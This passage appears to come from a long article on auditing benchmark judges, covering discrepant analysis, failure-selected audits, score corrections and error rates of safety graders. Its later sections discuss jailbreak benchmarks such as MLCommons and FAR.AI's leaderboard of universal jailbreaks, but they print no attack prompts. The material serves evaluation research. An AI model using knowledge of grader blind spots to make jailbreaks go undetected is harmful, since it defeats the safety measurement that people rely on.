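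Critics objected that the procedure can correct only the errors that make the new test look bad. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the resulting bias usually favours the new test. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, argued that the procedure can substantially overstate both specificity and sensitivity, the share of infected people that a test detects. He also objected on principle to letting a new test help decide who is infected, which discrepant analysis does by using the new test's result to choose which specimens get a third test.

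Green and colleagues had defended the procedure on narrower grounds, arguing that its bias in specificity was small and generally smaller than the bias from relying on culture, the older method of growing the organism. Hadgu rejected this too. In a later editorial, *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000), he cited in support Miller, another critic from the 1990s, and McAdam (2000), whose *Discrepant Analysis* used an invented example to show how far the procedure could inflate a test's results.

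The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes a worked example that gives some support to both sides. A new test and an established one agree on 211 of 220 people. A faultless third test agrees with the new one on 8 of the other 9. The new and established tests are both wrong about 7 of the 211, and 6 of those 7 have the condition. The table gives the new test's results, calculated from the counts in the guidance.

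| | Compared with the established test | After settling the disputes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement or accuracy | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Settling the disputes brings specificity closer to its true value, as Green and colleagues would expect. But it moves sensitivity further away, because the six people whom both tests missed still count as healthy. On a safety benchmark, the equivalent would be harmful responses that both the judge and the human readers labelled harmless. These would make the judge's recall look better than it is, and settling disputes would not correct the error.

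The FDA also points out that apparent agreement would rise even if the laboratory settled the disputes by flipping a coin. Revising a case can only change a disagreement into an agreement. In the invented example, coin flips would settle about 60 of the 120 disputes in the judge's favour, as many as the faultless check did. So the rise from 88% to 94% is no evidence that the judge is better than it first seemed.

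Auditors of automated graders make the same mistake if they recheck only the labels that differ from the judge's. People may have done this in the study of impossible coding requests.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of 209 articles, concludes that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. It mentions modified versions that also run the third test on some of the specimens where the first two tests agreed, but says more research is needed to establish whether these remove enough of the bias.

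Laboratories still retest disputed specimens, but they don't have to change the original results. Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, compared a new test for 22 respiratory viruses, subtypes and bacteria with an established one. They retested 86 disputed results with a third test, which agreed with the new test on 55 and with the established one on 31. They reported these counts but did not reclassify any results. The third test had its own design and sensitivity, was used only on disputed results, and was run after the specimens had been in storage for longer.

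This restraint lowered the new test's result for rhinovirus and enterovirus, which the panel reports as one target. The new test detected 172 of the 188 infections that the established test had found in newly collected specimens, or 91.5%. If Tai and colleagues had let the third test overrule the established one, then by their published counts, the result would have been 174 of 177, or 98.3%. The new test's manufacturer funded the study and would presumably have preferred the higher figure.

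### Cases selected because models failed them

Some audits start from questions that models often fail, rather than from disagreements with a separate reference label. The physics audit did this on four of its six benchmarks. The selection problem is similar. A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key or the judge is wrong, so faulty questions are more common among the failures than in the whole benchmark.

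Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much more common they are, using image classifiers and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark in which a classifier names an object in each photograph. Two groups of researchers have had people relabel all the images, so Guo could count the wrong labels in any subset.

| Images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All images | 11.1% |
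| Images that ResNet-50, an older classifier, got wrong | 28% |
| Images that all 66 classifiers got wrong | 61% |

Of the 1,892 images in the last row, 1,833 had a clear enough relabelling to count. An auditor who checked only these would find most of the labels wrong and might conclude that ImageNet was worthless, though about 89% of its labels are right. The other relabelling found more errors, in 15.7% of all images and 69% of those that every classifier failed.

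The 1,892 images also contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. On the other wrongly labelled images, at least one classifier gave the same wrong label as the benchmark. The median classifier disagreed with only 53% of the wrong labels, so an audit of its disagreements would have missed nearly half of them. One likely reason is that the classifiers learned from training labels with similar mistakes.

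An auditor can't use a standard factor to extrapolate from the failed cases to the whole benchmark. Guo fitted a curve that predicts the share of wrong labels from the share of images that classifiers fail, and it worked well for new classifiers on the same images. On ImageNet-V2, a separate set of photographs, the curve predicted that 46% of the images that every classifier failed would have wrong labels, but the true share was 67%.

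The effect can also disappear. ImageNet-A contains only images that a classifier got wrong, but a single annotator found wrong labels on just 10% of a sample, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. People had selected clear images of single objects from the classifier's failures, which may have removed many of the wrong labels. The classifier also had only 200 possible answers instead of 1,000. In Guo's tests, this restriction reduced the number of misclassified images without making wrong labels more common among them.

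OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified raises the same problem with a different kind of judge. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The judge is a fixed rule that accepts a model's code change if it passes a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

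The 82 flawed problems are 59.4% of the 138 audited, but 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 16.4% is a minimum, since the other 362 problems may contain flawed tests too. If 5% of those were flawed, the total would be about 100 problems, or 20%. Even the minimum is serious, because a model that solved every problem correctly could lose up to 16 points.

Tests can also be too easy to pass. An audit of failures is unlikely to find this fault, because such tests record wrong solutions as passes. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for it by having maintainers of three of the 12 projects review changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would not have merged many of these changes. They also reviewed the original human solutions, an important control because a maintainer may reject working code for its style. The reviews covered only 95 of the 500 problems,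 but they could reveal errors that OpenAI's selection could not.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, by running an automated pipeline over the whole dataset instead of starting with a subset of failures. The share of flawed tasks it found can therefore describe the whole benchmark. However, the pipeline used records of failed attempts to flag problems, so it may still be better at finding tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code.

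Audits of one benchmark that examine only the tasks a model failed also become harder to compare with each other as models improve. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At those rates, the number of tasks a model failed would have fallen from about 560 to about 140, and flawed tasks would probably have made up a growing share of them.

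Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are flawed and every model fails them. A model that also fails half of the 900 sound tasks has 550 failures, of which 18% are flawed tasks. A better model that fails only 5% of the sound tasks has 145 failures, of which 69% are flawed tasks. The benchmark has not changed, but an auditor who compared the two percentages might think it had become much worse.

### Sampling the agreed cases

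Auditors can remedy this by also checking some of the agreed cases. The FDA guidance describes a design in which the third test covers all disputes and a random sample of agreements. The auditor then has to weight the sampled cases, since each represents several that nobody checked.

In the invented example, an auditor might check all 120 disputes and a random 200 of the 880 agreed cases. Each sampled case then stands for 880 / 200 = 4.4 cases. If the judge and the reference are both wrong on 6 of the 200, the estimated number of shared errors is

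6 × 4.4 ≈ 26

and the estimated accuracy is 91.4%. Without the weights, the auditor would count only 6 shared errors and report 93.4%.

With 6 errors in the sample, the judge's true accuracy could still plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 93%. But 94% is probably too high, and the auditor could not have learned that from further work on the disputes.

When shared errors are rare, an auditor has to sample many agreed cases to find them. If the 880 agreed cases contained only 4 errors, a sample of 200 would miss all of them more than a third of the time. On a large benchmark, an auditor would have to read about 600 agreed cases without finding an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% are wrong. That is five times as many as the 120 disputes.

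Often this precision is unnecessary. After reading 200 agreed cases and finding no errors, the auditor can be fairly confident that shared errors inflate the accuracy by at most about 1.3 points. If a difference that small cannot change any conclusion, the auditor has little reason to read more cases.

Rare shared errors matter much more when the benchmark is meant to detect something rare. Suppose human readers label 40 of 1,000 responses as harmful and the judge flags 36 of these, for a recall of 90%. If the readers and the judge both missed another 10 harmful responses, the judge's true recall is 36 / 50, or 72%, although its accuracy falls by only one point. Here the auditor should take the sample from the responses that both called harmless, since these include all the missed ones.

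An auditor can also check more of the cases that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a second judge, from an unrelated model family, rejects the shared verdict on 80 of the 880 agreed cases, including 20 of the 26 shared errors. The auditor could check all 80 and a random 120 of the remaining 800, weighting each of the 120 by 800 / 120, or about 6.7. This takes the same 200 checks, but the typical error in the estimated number of shared errors falls from about nine cases to about six. The auditor still needs the random 120 to find mistakes that the second judge makes too.

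It is better for people to do the checking if possible, because a language model may make the same errors as the judge, and these shared errors do the most damage in the agreed cases. Guo used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-A and counted a label as wrong only if both flagged it. This method found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found. An auditor who relied on it would have concluded that there were almost no errors.

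### What the disagreements are good for

An auditor who wants to repair a benchmark should still start with the disagreements, because faults are more concentrated there. Reading the 1,892 ImageNet images that every classifier failed would turn up about 1,100 wrong labels, while reading the same number of random images would turn up about 200. Each confirmed fault is real however the auditor found it, and OpenAI did not need to know the rate of flaws in all 500 problems to decide that 82 flawed ones were too many.

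The disagreements can also show whether the judge or the reference label is right more often, if the third check is reliable. In the FDA example, the new test was right in 8 disagreements and the established test in 1, so the new test was right about seven more people. But the disagreements don't show how many errors each test made in total. Judging by them alone, the established test made eight times as many errors as the new one, but the actual totals were 15 for the established test and 8 for the new one.

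The most useful result of a disagreement-only audit is usually a list of the kinds of fault that occur. The list may be incomplete, because a kind of fault that always makes the judge and the reference wrong in the same way never produces a dispute. But the auditor can use it to search the rest of the benchmark. For example, if a dispute reveals that an answer key names a company's former head as the current one, the auditor can check the key for every question about who currently holds a position, including questions where the judge and the key agree.

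## Which cause shifts the benchmark score most?

Every false positive raises a benchmark score by one response, and every false negative lowers it by one. A cause of error therefore shifts the score only if it produces more errors of one kind than of the other:

net effect of a category = (false positives − false negatives) / all responses

Suppose a judge misjudges 100 of 1,000 responses, and an auditor sorts the errors into three categories. The counts are invented.

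| Cause | False positives | False negatives | Share of errors | Net effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous outputs | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| Lenient scoring | 30 | 5 | 35% | +2.5 points |
| Refusals | 5 | 10 | 15% | −0.5 points |
| **All** | **60** | **40** | **100%** | **+2.0 points** |

Lenient scoring causes about a third of the errors and more than accounts for the two-point excess in the score. Ambiguity causes half of the errors but doesn't change the score.

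The best repair depends on how the verdicts will be used. Correcting the errors on ambiguous cases would raise the judge's accuracy from 90% to 95%, but the score would still be two points too high. Correcting the errors from lenient scoring would raise accuracy to 93.5% and leave the score half a point too high. Correcting only the errors on refusals would fix 15 verdicts but make the score less accurate, at 2.5 points too high.

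If the 1,000 responses are a random sample from a larger benchmark, the net effects are also uncertain. Lenient scoring could plausibly raise the score by 1.4 to 3.6 points, and refusals could plausibly change it by −1.3 to +0.3 points, so the auditor can't be sure that refusals lower the score.

The errors in a category can also cancel out overall and still change a ranking. Suppose the 1,000 responses come from two systems, 500 from each. If ambiguity produces 20 false positives and 5 false negatives for System A, and 5 false positives and 20 false negatives for System B, then ambiguity raises A's score by three points and lowers B's by three. The auditor should therefore calculate each category's net effect separately for each system.

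### From the true rate to the reported rate

The net effect also depends on how many responses deserve a yes. Let *p* be the true share of such responses. The judge accepts some fraction of them, its sensitivity (another name for recall), and accepts some fraction of the rest, its false-positive rate. Adding the two groups gives

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)

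If 600 of the 1,000 responses in the example are correct, the judge's sensitivity is 560 / 600, or 93.3%, and its false-positive rate is 60 / 400, or 15%. The observed rate is 0.933 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 62%.

With the same error rates, the judge's score would be 38.5% for a system that is right 30% of the time and 85.5% for one that is right 90% of the time. The weak system's score would be 8.5 points too high and the strong system's 4.5 points too low, so a true gap of 60 points would shrink to 47.

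Solving the formula for *p* gives the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the correction used earlier for an imperfect error labeller, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It magnifies errors when its denominator is small. If a judge accepts 60% of correct responses and 50% of incorrect ones, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

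### A judge that flags safe responses

False positives distort a benchmark score most when the benchmark measures something rare, because most cases are negative and any of them can be wrongly flagged. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually high error rates. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, put 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak methods. A group of language-model judges marked each response safe or unsafe. On 859 responses with human labels, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. MLCommons had tuned the judges to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to increase false positives.

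If those rates held on the benchmark, a true unsafe rate of 5% would give a measured rate of 0.836 × 0.05 + 0.379 × 0.95, or about 40%. A true rate of 20% would give about 47%, so quadrupling the true rate would raise the measured rate by only about 7 percentage points.

Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise, but reply that MLCommons grades each system by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. The comparison is meant to cancel part of the error that all systems share, but they warn that errors may differ between attacks, hazards, systems and conditions, and so may not cancel evenly.

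False positives cause a further problem, even if the error rates are identical for every system. They add to every rate, so dividing by a reference doesn't cancel them as it does missed cases, which shrink every rate by the same factor. The next table applies MLCommons' error rates to invented systems, with a reference system that is truly unsafe 5% of the time.

| True unsafe rate | Reported rate | True ratio | Reported ratio | Deserved grade | Reported grade |
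|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9% | 0 | 0.94 | Excellent | Good |
| 5% (reference) | 40.2% | 1 | 1 | Good | Good |
| 20% | 47.0% | 4 | 1.17 | Poor | Good |
| 50% | 60.8% | 10 | 1.51 | Poor | Fair |

The ranking survives, but the grades hardly distinguish the systems.

The judges' error rates on the benchmark can't have been this high. Across all systems, they flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to rewritten ones. With a false-positive rate of 37.9%, they would have flagged more than that even if every response had been safe, so the correction formula gives impossible true rates of −59% and −42%. If the judges flagged unsafe responses more often than safe ones, their false-positive rate was at most about 11% on plain requests and 19% on rewritten ones.

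The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's. They came from 15 requests, ten jailbreak methods and 12 models, and may have included fewer plain refusals, which judges can easily recognise as safe. The labels may also be inaccurate. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88, but one person labelled the other 819.

This leaves the benchmark's main result uncertain. MLCommons subtracts the unsafe rate on plain requests from the rate on rewritten ones and reports that jailbreaks raised it by 7.57 percentage points. But suppose that 7% of responses were unsafe in both conditions and the judges missed 16.4% of them. A false-positive rate that rose from 5.6% on plain requests to 13.8% on rewritten ones would then produce the whole increase. The jailbreaks probably had some effect, but we can't tell from the published error rates how much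 of the increase is real.

### When error rates differ between systems

If a judge has the same error rates on two systems, and its sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate, it will rank them correctly given enough responses. If its error rates differ between the systems, it may rank them wrongly. Suppose 10% of System A's responses and 15% of System B's are unsafe, and the judge flags 80% of the unsafe responses from each. If it also flags 10% of A's safe responses but only 3% of B's, it flags 17% of A's responses overall and 14.6% of B's, so the safer system looks worse.

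Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, published error rates by model and by domain, which makes it possible to look for such differences. The research organisation FAR.AI tested how well leading models resist combinations of jailbreak methods. A response counted as a success for the attacker only if three automated graders, all run on GPT-5.4-mini, scored it highly enough. In a check on 600 responses, the graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. (Reviewers had rechecked only the 84 disagreements, which reduced the number of errors to 66 and may flatter the graders.)

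| Domain | Real successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Expected score of a jailbreak that always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 66.7% |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 (26.9%) | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 73.1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 77.1% |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 81.0% |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 0 of 92 (0%) | 88.6% |

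The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal in a domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of the domain's 72 requests. At the error rates above, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would have an expected score of 66.7%, below the threshold. In a random search through 1,000 combinations, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology. The graders' misses could explain that exception, though the models may also be better defended in biology.

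The graders' misses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the graders missed successes at the same rates on explosives, a perfect jailbreak would be expected to fall short there too, but FAR.AI found several. It also found ten universal biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3, using combinations an expert chose. The graders probably miss fewer successes when a jailbreak works well.

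FAR.AI's sampling method supports the same conclusion. The 246 real successes came from 400 responses by Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chosen so that the graders had counted about half as successes. People confirmed 188 of the 194 that the graders had counted as successes and found 58 more among the other 206, so the graders missed 23.6% of real successes overall. If those proportions held generally, the graders would miss about 11% of real successes for a jailbreak they scored at 70%, but 72% for one they scored at 10%. The 23.6% figure therefore depends on the half-and-half mix, and an auditor should not use it in the correction formula for a different mix.

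Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not affect the comparison between models. The graders did miss similar shares of successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), although the true rate could plausibly be about ten points higher for Gemini and seven for Grok. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, people found no real successes among 200 responses, so nobody knows what share the graders would miss. The check also didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the leaderboard reports no universal jailbreaks.

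The ranking is probably still right. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the graders would have to be far worse at recognising successes on the other two models to have missed similar numbers there. The claim that those two models have none is less certain.

### Judges moved to new models and attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether safety judges stay accurate on unfamiliar material. It compared the verdicts of four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and about 58% of Gemma-27B's.

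Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge, another of the judges, scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results apply to responses that are hard to judge. To save labour, people labelled only responses that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They found 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The harmless ones had already misled one judge, so it isn't surprising that they misled others. The same judges would probably do much better on ordinary output, which includes many plain refusals. The comparisons between models and attacks are more informative than the average, although the first judge's selection may have affected them too.

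False positives also accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. A common rule counts an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the responses. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one in a set of 100 independent harmless responses. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterward.

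The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't restore harmful responses that the judge missed, so the result is sensitivity × *p* instead of *p*. If two attacks each succeed 30% of the time and the judge detects 90% of one's successes and 60% of the other's, their corrected rates are 27% and 18%. The study can't rule out such a difference in detection because nobody labelled the responses that the first judge had marked harmless.

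The multiplication can also understate the success of an attack that produces several flagged responses per request. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful, a request with five of them has a 71% chance of including at least one harmful response, assuming independence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

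### Statistical models of the judge

An auditor who wants to compare many systems, graders and kinds of response can estimate all their effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose doing this with Bayesian regression. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simple version would be

log-odds of a yes = baseline + grader + system + (grader × system) + item

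The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a yes to the probability of a no. The grader term is positive for a judge that gives a yes more often than people do. The grader × system term measures whether that difference varies between systems, so it matters most when deciding whether to trust a ranking. A term for length can similarly test whether a judge is biased towards long answers.

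The framework can also distinguish noise from a consistent shift. In one example, graders disagreed so much that a standard agreement statistic fell below zero. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average tendency to score high or low, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in strictness. However, they simulated all the data, so their results show that the method can recover effects built into the data but not how well it works with real judges. The method also uses human scores as the reference, so faulty human labels would look like bias in the judge.

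*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, appears to be a later version of the same framework. It focuses more on correcting biases, for example by simulating how much graders would agree without those biases, without having to run the judge again. Its examples are also simulated.

To use error categories in such a regression, the auditor would add a term for a feature such as "contains a partial refusal" and another for grader × feature. The second term estimates how much the judge's verdicts differ from people's on those responses. Like the net effect, this estimate can be zero even when there are many errors. It would be near zero for ambiguity in the table at the start of this section. To estimate the two kinds of error separately, the auditor could instead model the judge's verdict from the human label, the feature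 and their interaction.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, focus on estimating the true rate. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, uses a small set of responses with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with judge labels only. It searches for the true rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make all the observed labels most probable, while limiting the last two to ranges estimated from the small set. For example, if the judge flagged 16 of 20 responses that people labelled unsafe, the method would limit sensitivity to between roughly 67% and 87%.

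The limits prevent a few unlucky labels from producing an absurd estimate, but the gain is modest. On real data, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best alternatives, roughly as much as 10% more human labels would. A version that estimates error rates separately for different groups of responses reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

Both versions assume that the two sets are random samples of the same system's responses and that the judge behaves the same way on both. If the limits exclude the judge's real error rates, the estimate is biased, and collecting more judge verdicts will not remove the bias. An error in the assumed false-positive rate is especially harmful when unsafe responses are rare. If 5% of responses are truly unsafe, a one-point error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as a one-point error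 in sensitivity. For MLCommons, a constrained estimate could not be as absurd as −59%, but it would probably still be wrong if the limits came from the 859 labelled responses.

Shen and colleagues group responses by the judge's confidence, but an auditor could group them by error category instead. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe plain refusals and 40% of other safe responses as unsafe. Plain refusals make up 90% of System A's responses and 50% of System B's. If neither system gives any unsafe responses, the judge still flags 8.5% of A's responses and 22.5% of B's. Correcting the flagged rate for each kind of response with that kind's error rates, then weighting the results by how common each kind is, gives an unsafe rate of zero for both systems. As with other comparisons of error rates, the categories have to describe the response, not the judge's mistake.

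### How many labelled cases are needed

The number of human labels depends on how precise the estimate has to be and how informative the judge is. Shen and colleagues derive the variance of the estimate without limits on the error rates. If judge verdicts are plentiful, their result implies that a 95% interval of ± *w* needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ²) / *w*²

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The table applies this to a true unsafe rate of 20%.

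| Judge | ρ² | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, people only | 0 | 246 | 1,537 |
| Error rates from Maple and colleagues | 0.13 | 213 | 1,331 |
| Error rates from Timm and colleagues | 0.62 | 94 | 583 |

Even unlimited verdicts from a judge with MLCommons' published error rates would save only 33 of the 246 labels, while a judge with FAR.AI's rates would save more than half. The number of labels needed in each case is a minimum, since Dubois and colleagues warn that the usual interval formulas often understate the uncertainty when data are limited. The labelled responses also have to be a random sample of all responses, including those where nobody suspects an error.

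Comparing two systems takes more labels, because the auditor has to measure the grader's error rates on each system separately and the uncertainties add up. For an interval of ±5 points on the difference between two systems with true rates near 20%, the auditor would need about 426 labels per system with MLCommons' error rates, or 187 with FAR.AI's.

Estimating separate error rates for each category requires even more labels. Estimating a false-positive rate of about 20% to within ten points takes 62 safe responses from that category, and estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to the same precision takes 62 unsafe ones. With five categories and two systems, that makes 20 rates and 1,240 labels. A hierarchical regression can reduce the number by treating the rates as similar to one another, so that labels from other categories help estimate the rates for categories with few labels. With only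 200 labels, an auditor could correct one system's overall score to within about five points, but would have to merge most of the categories before estimating their error rates.
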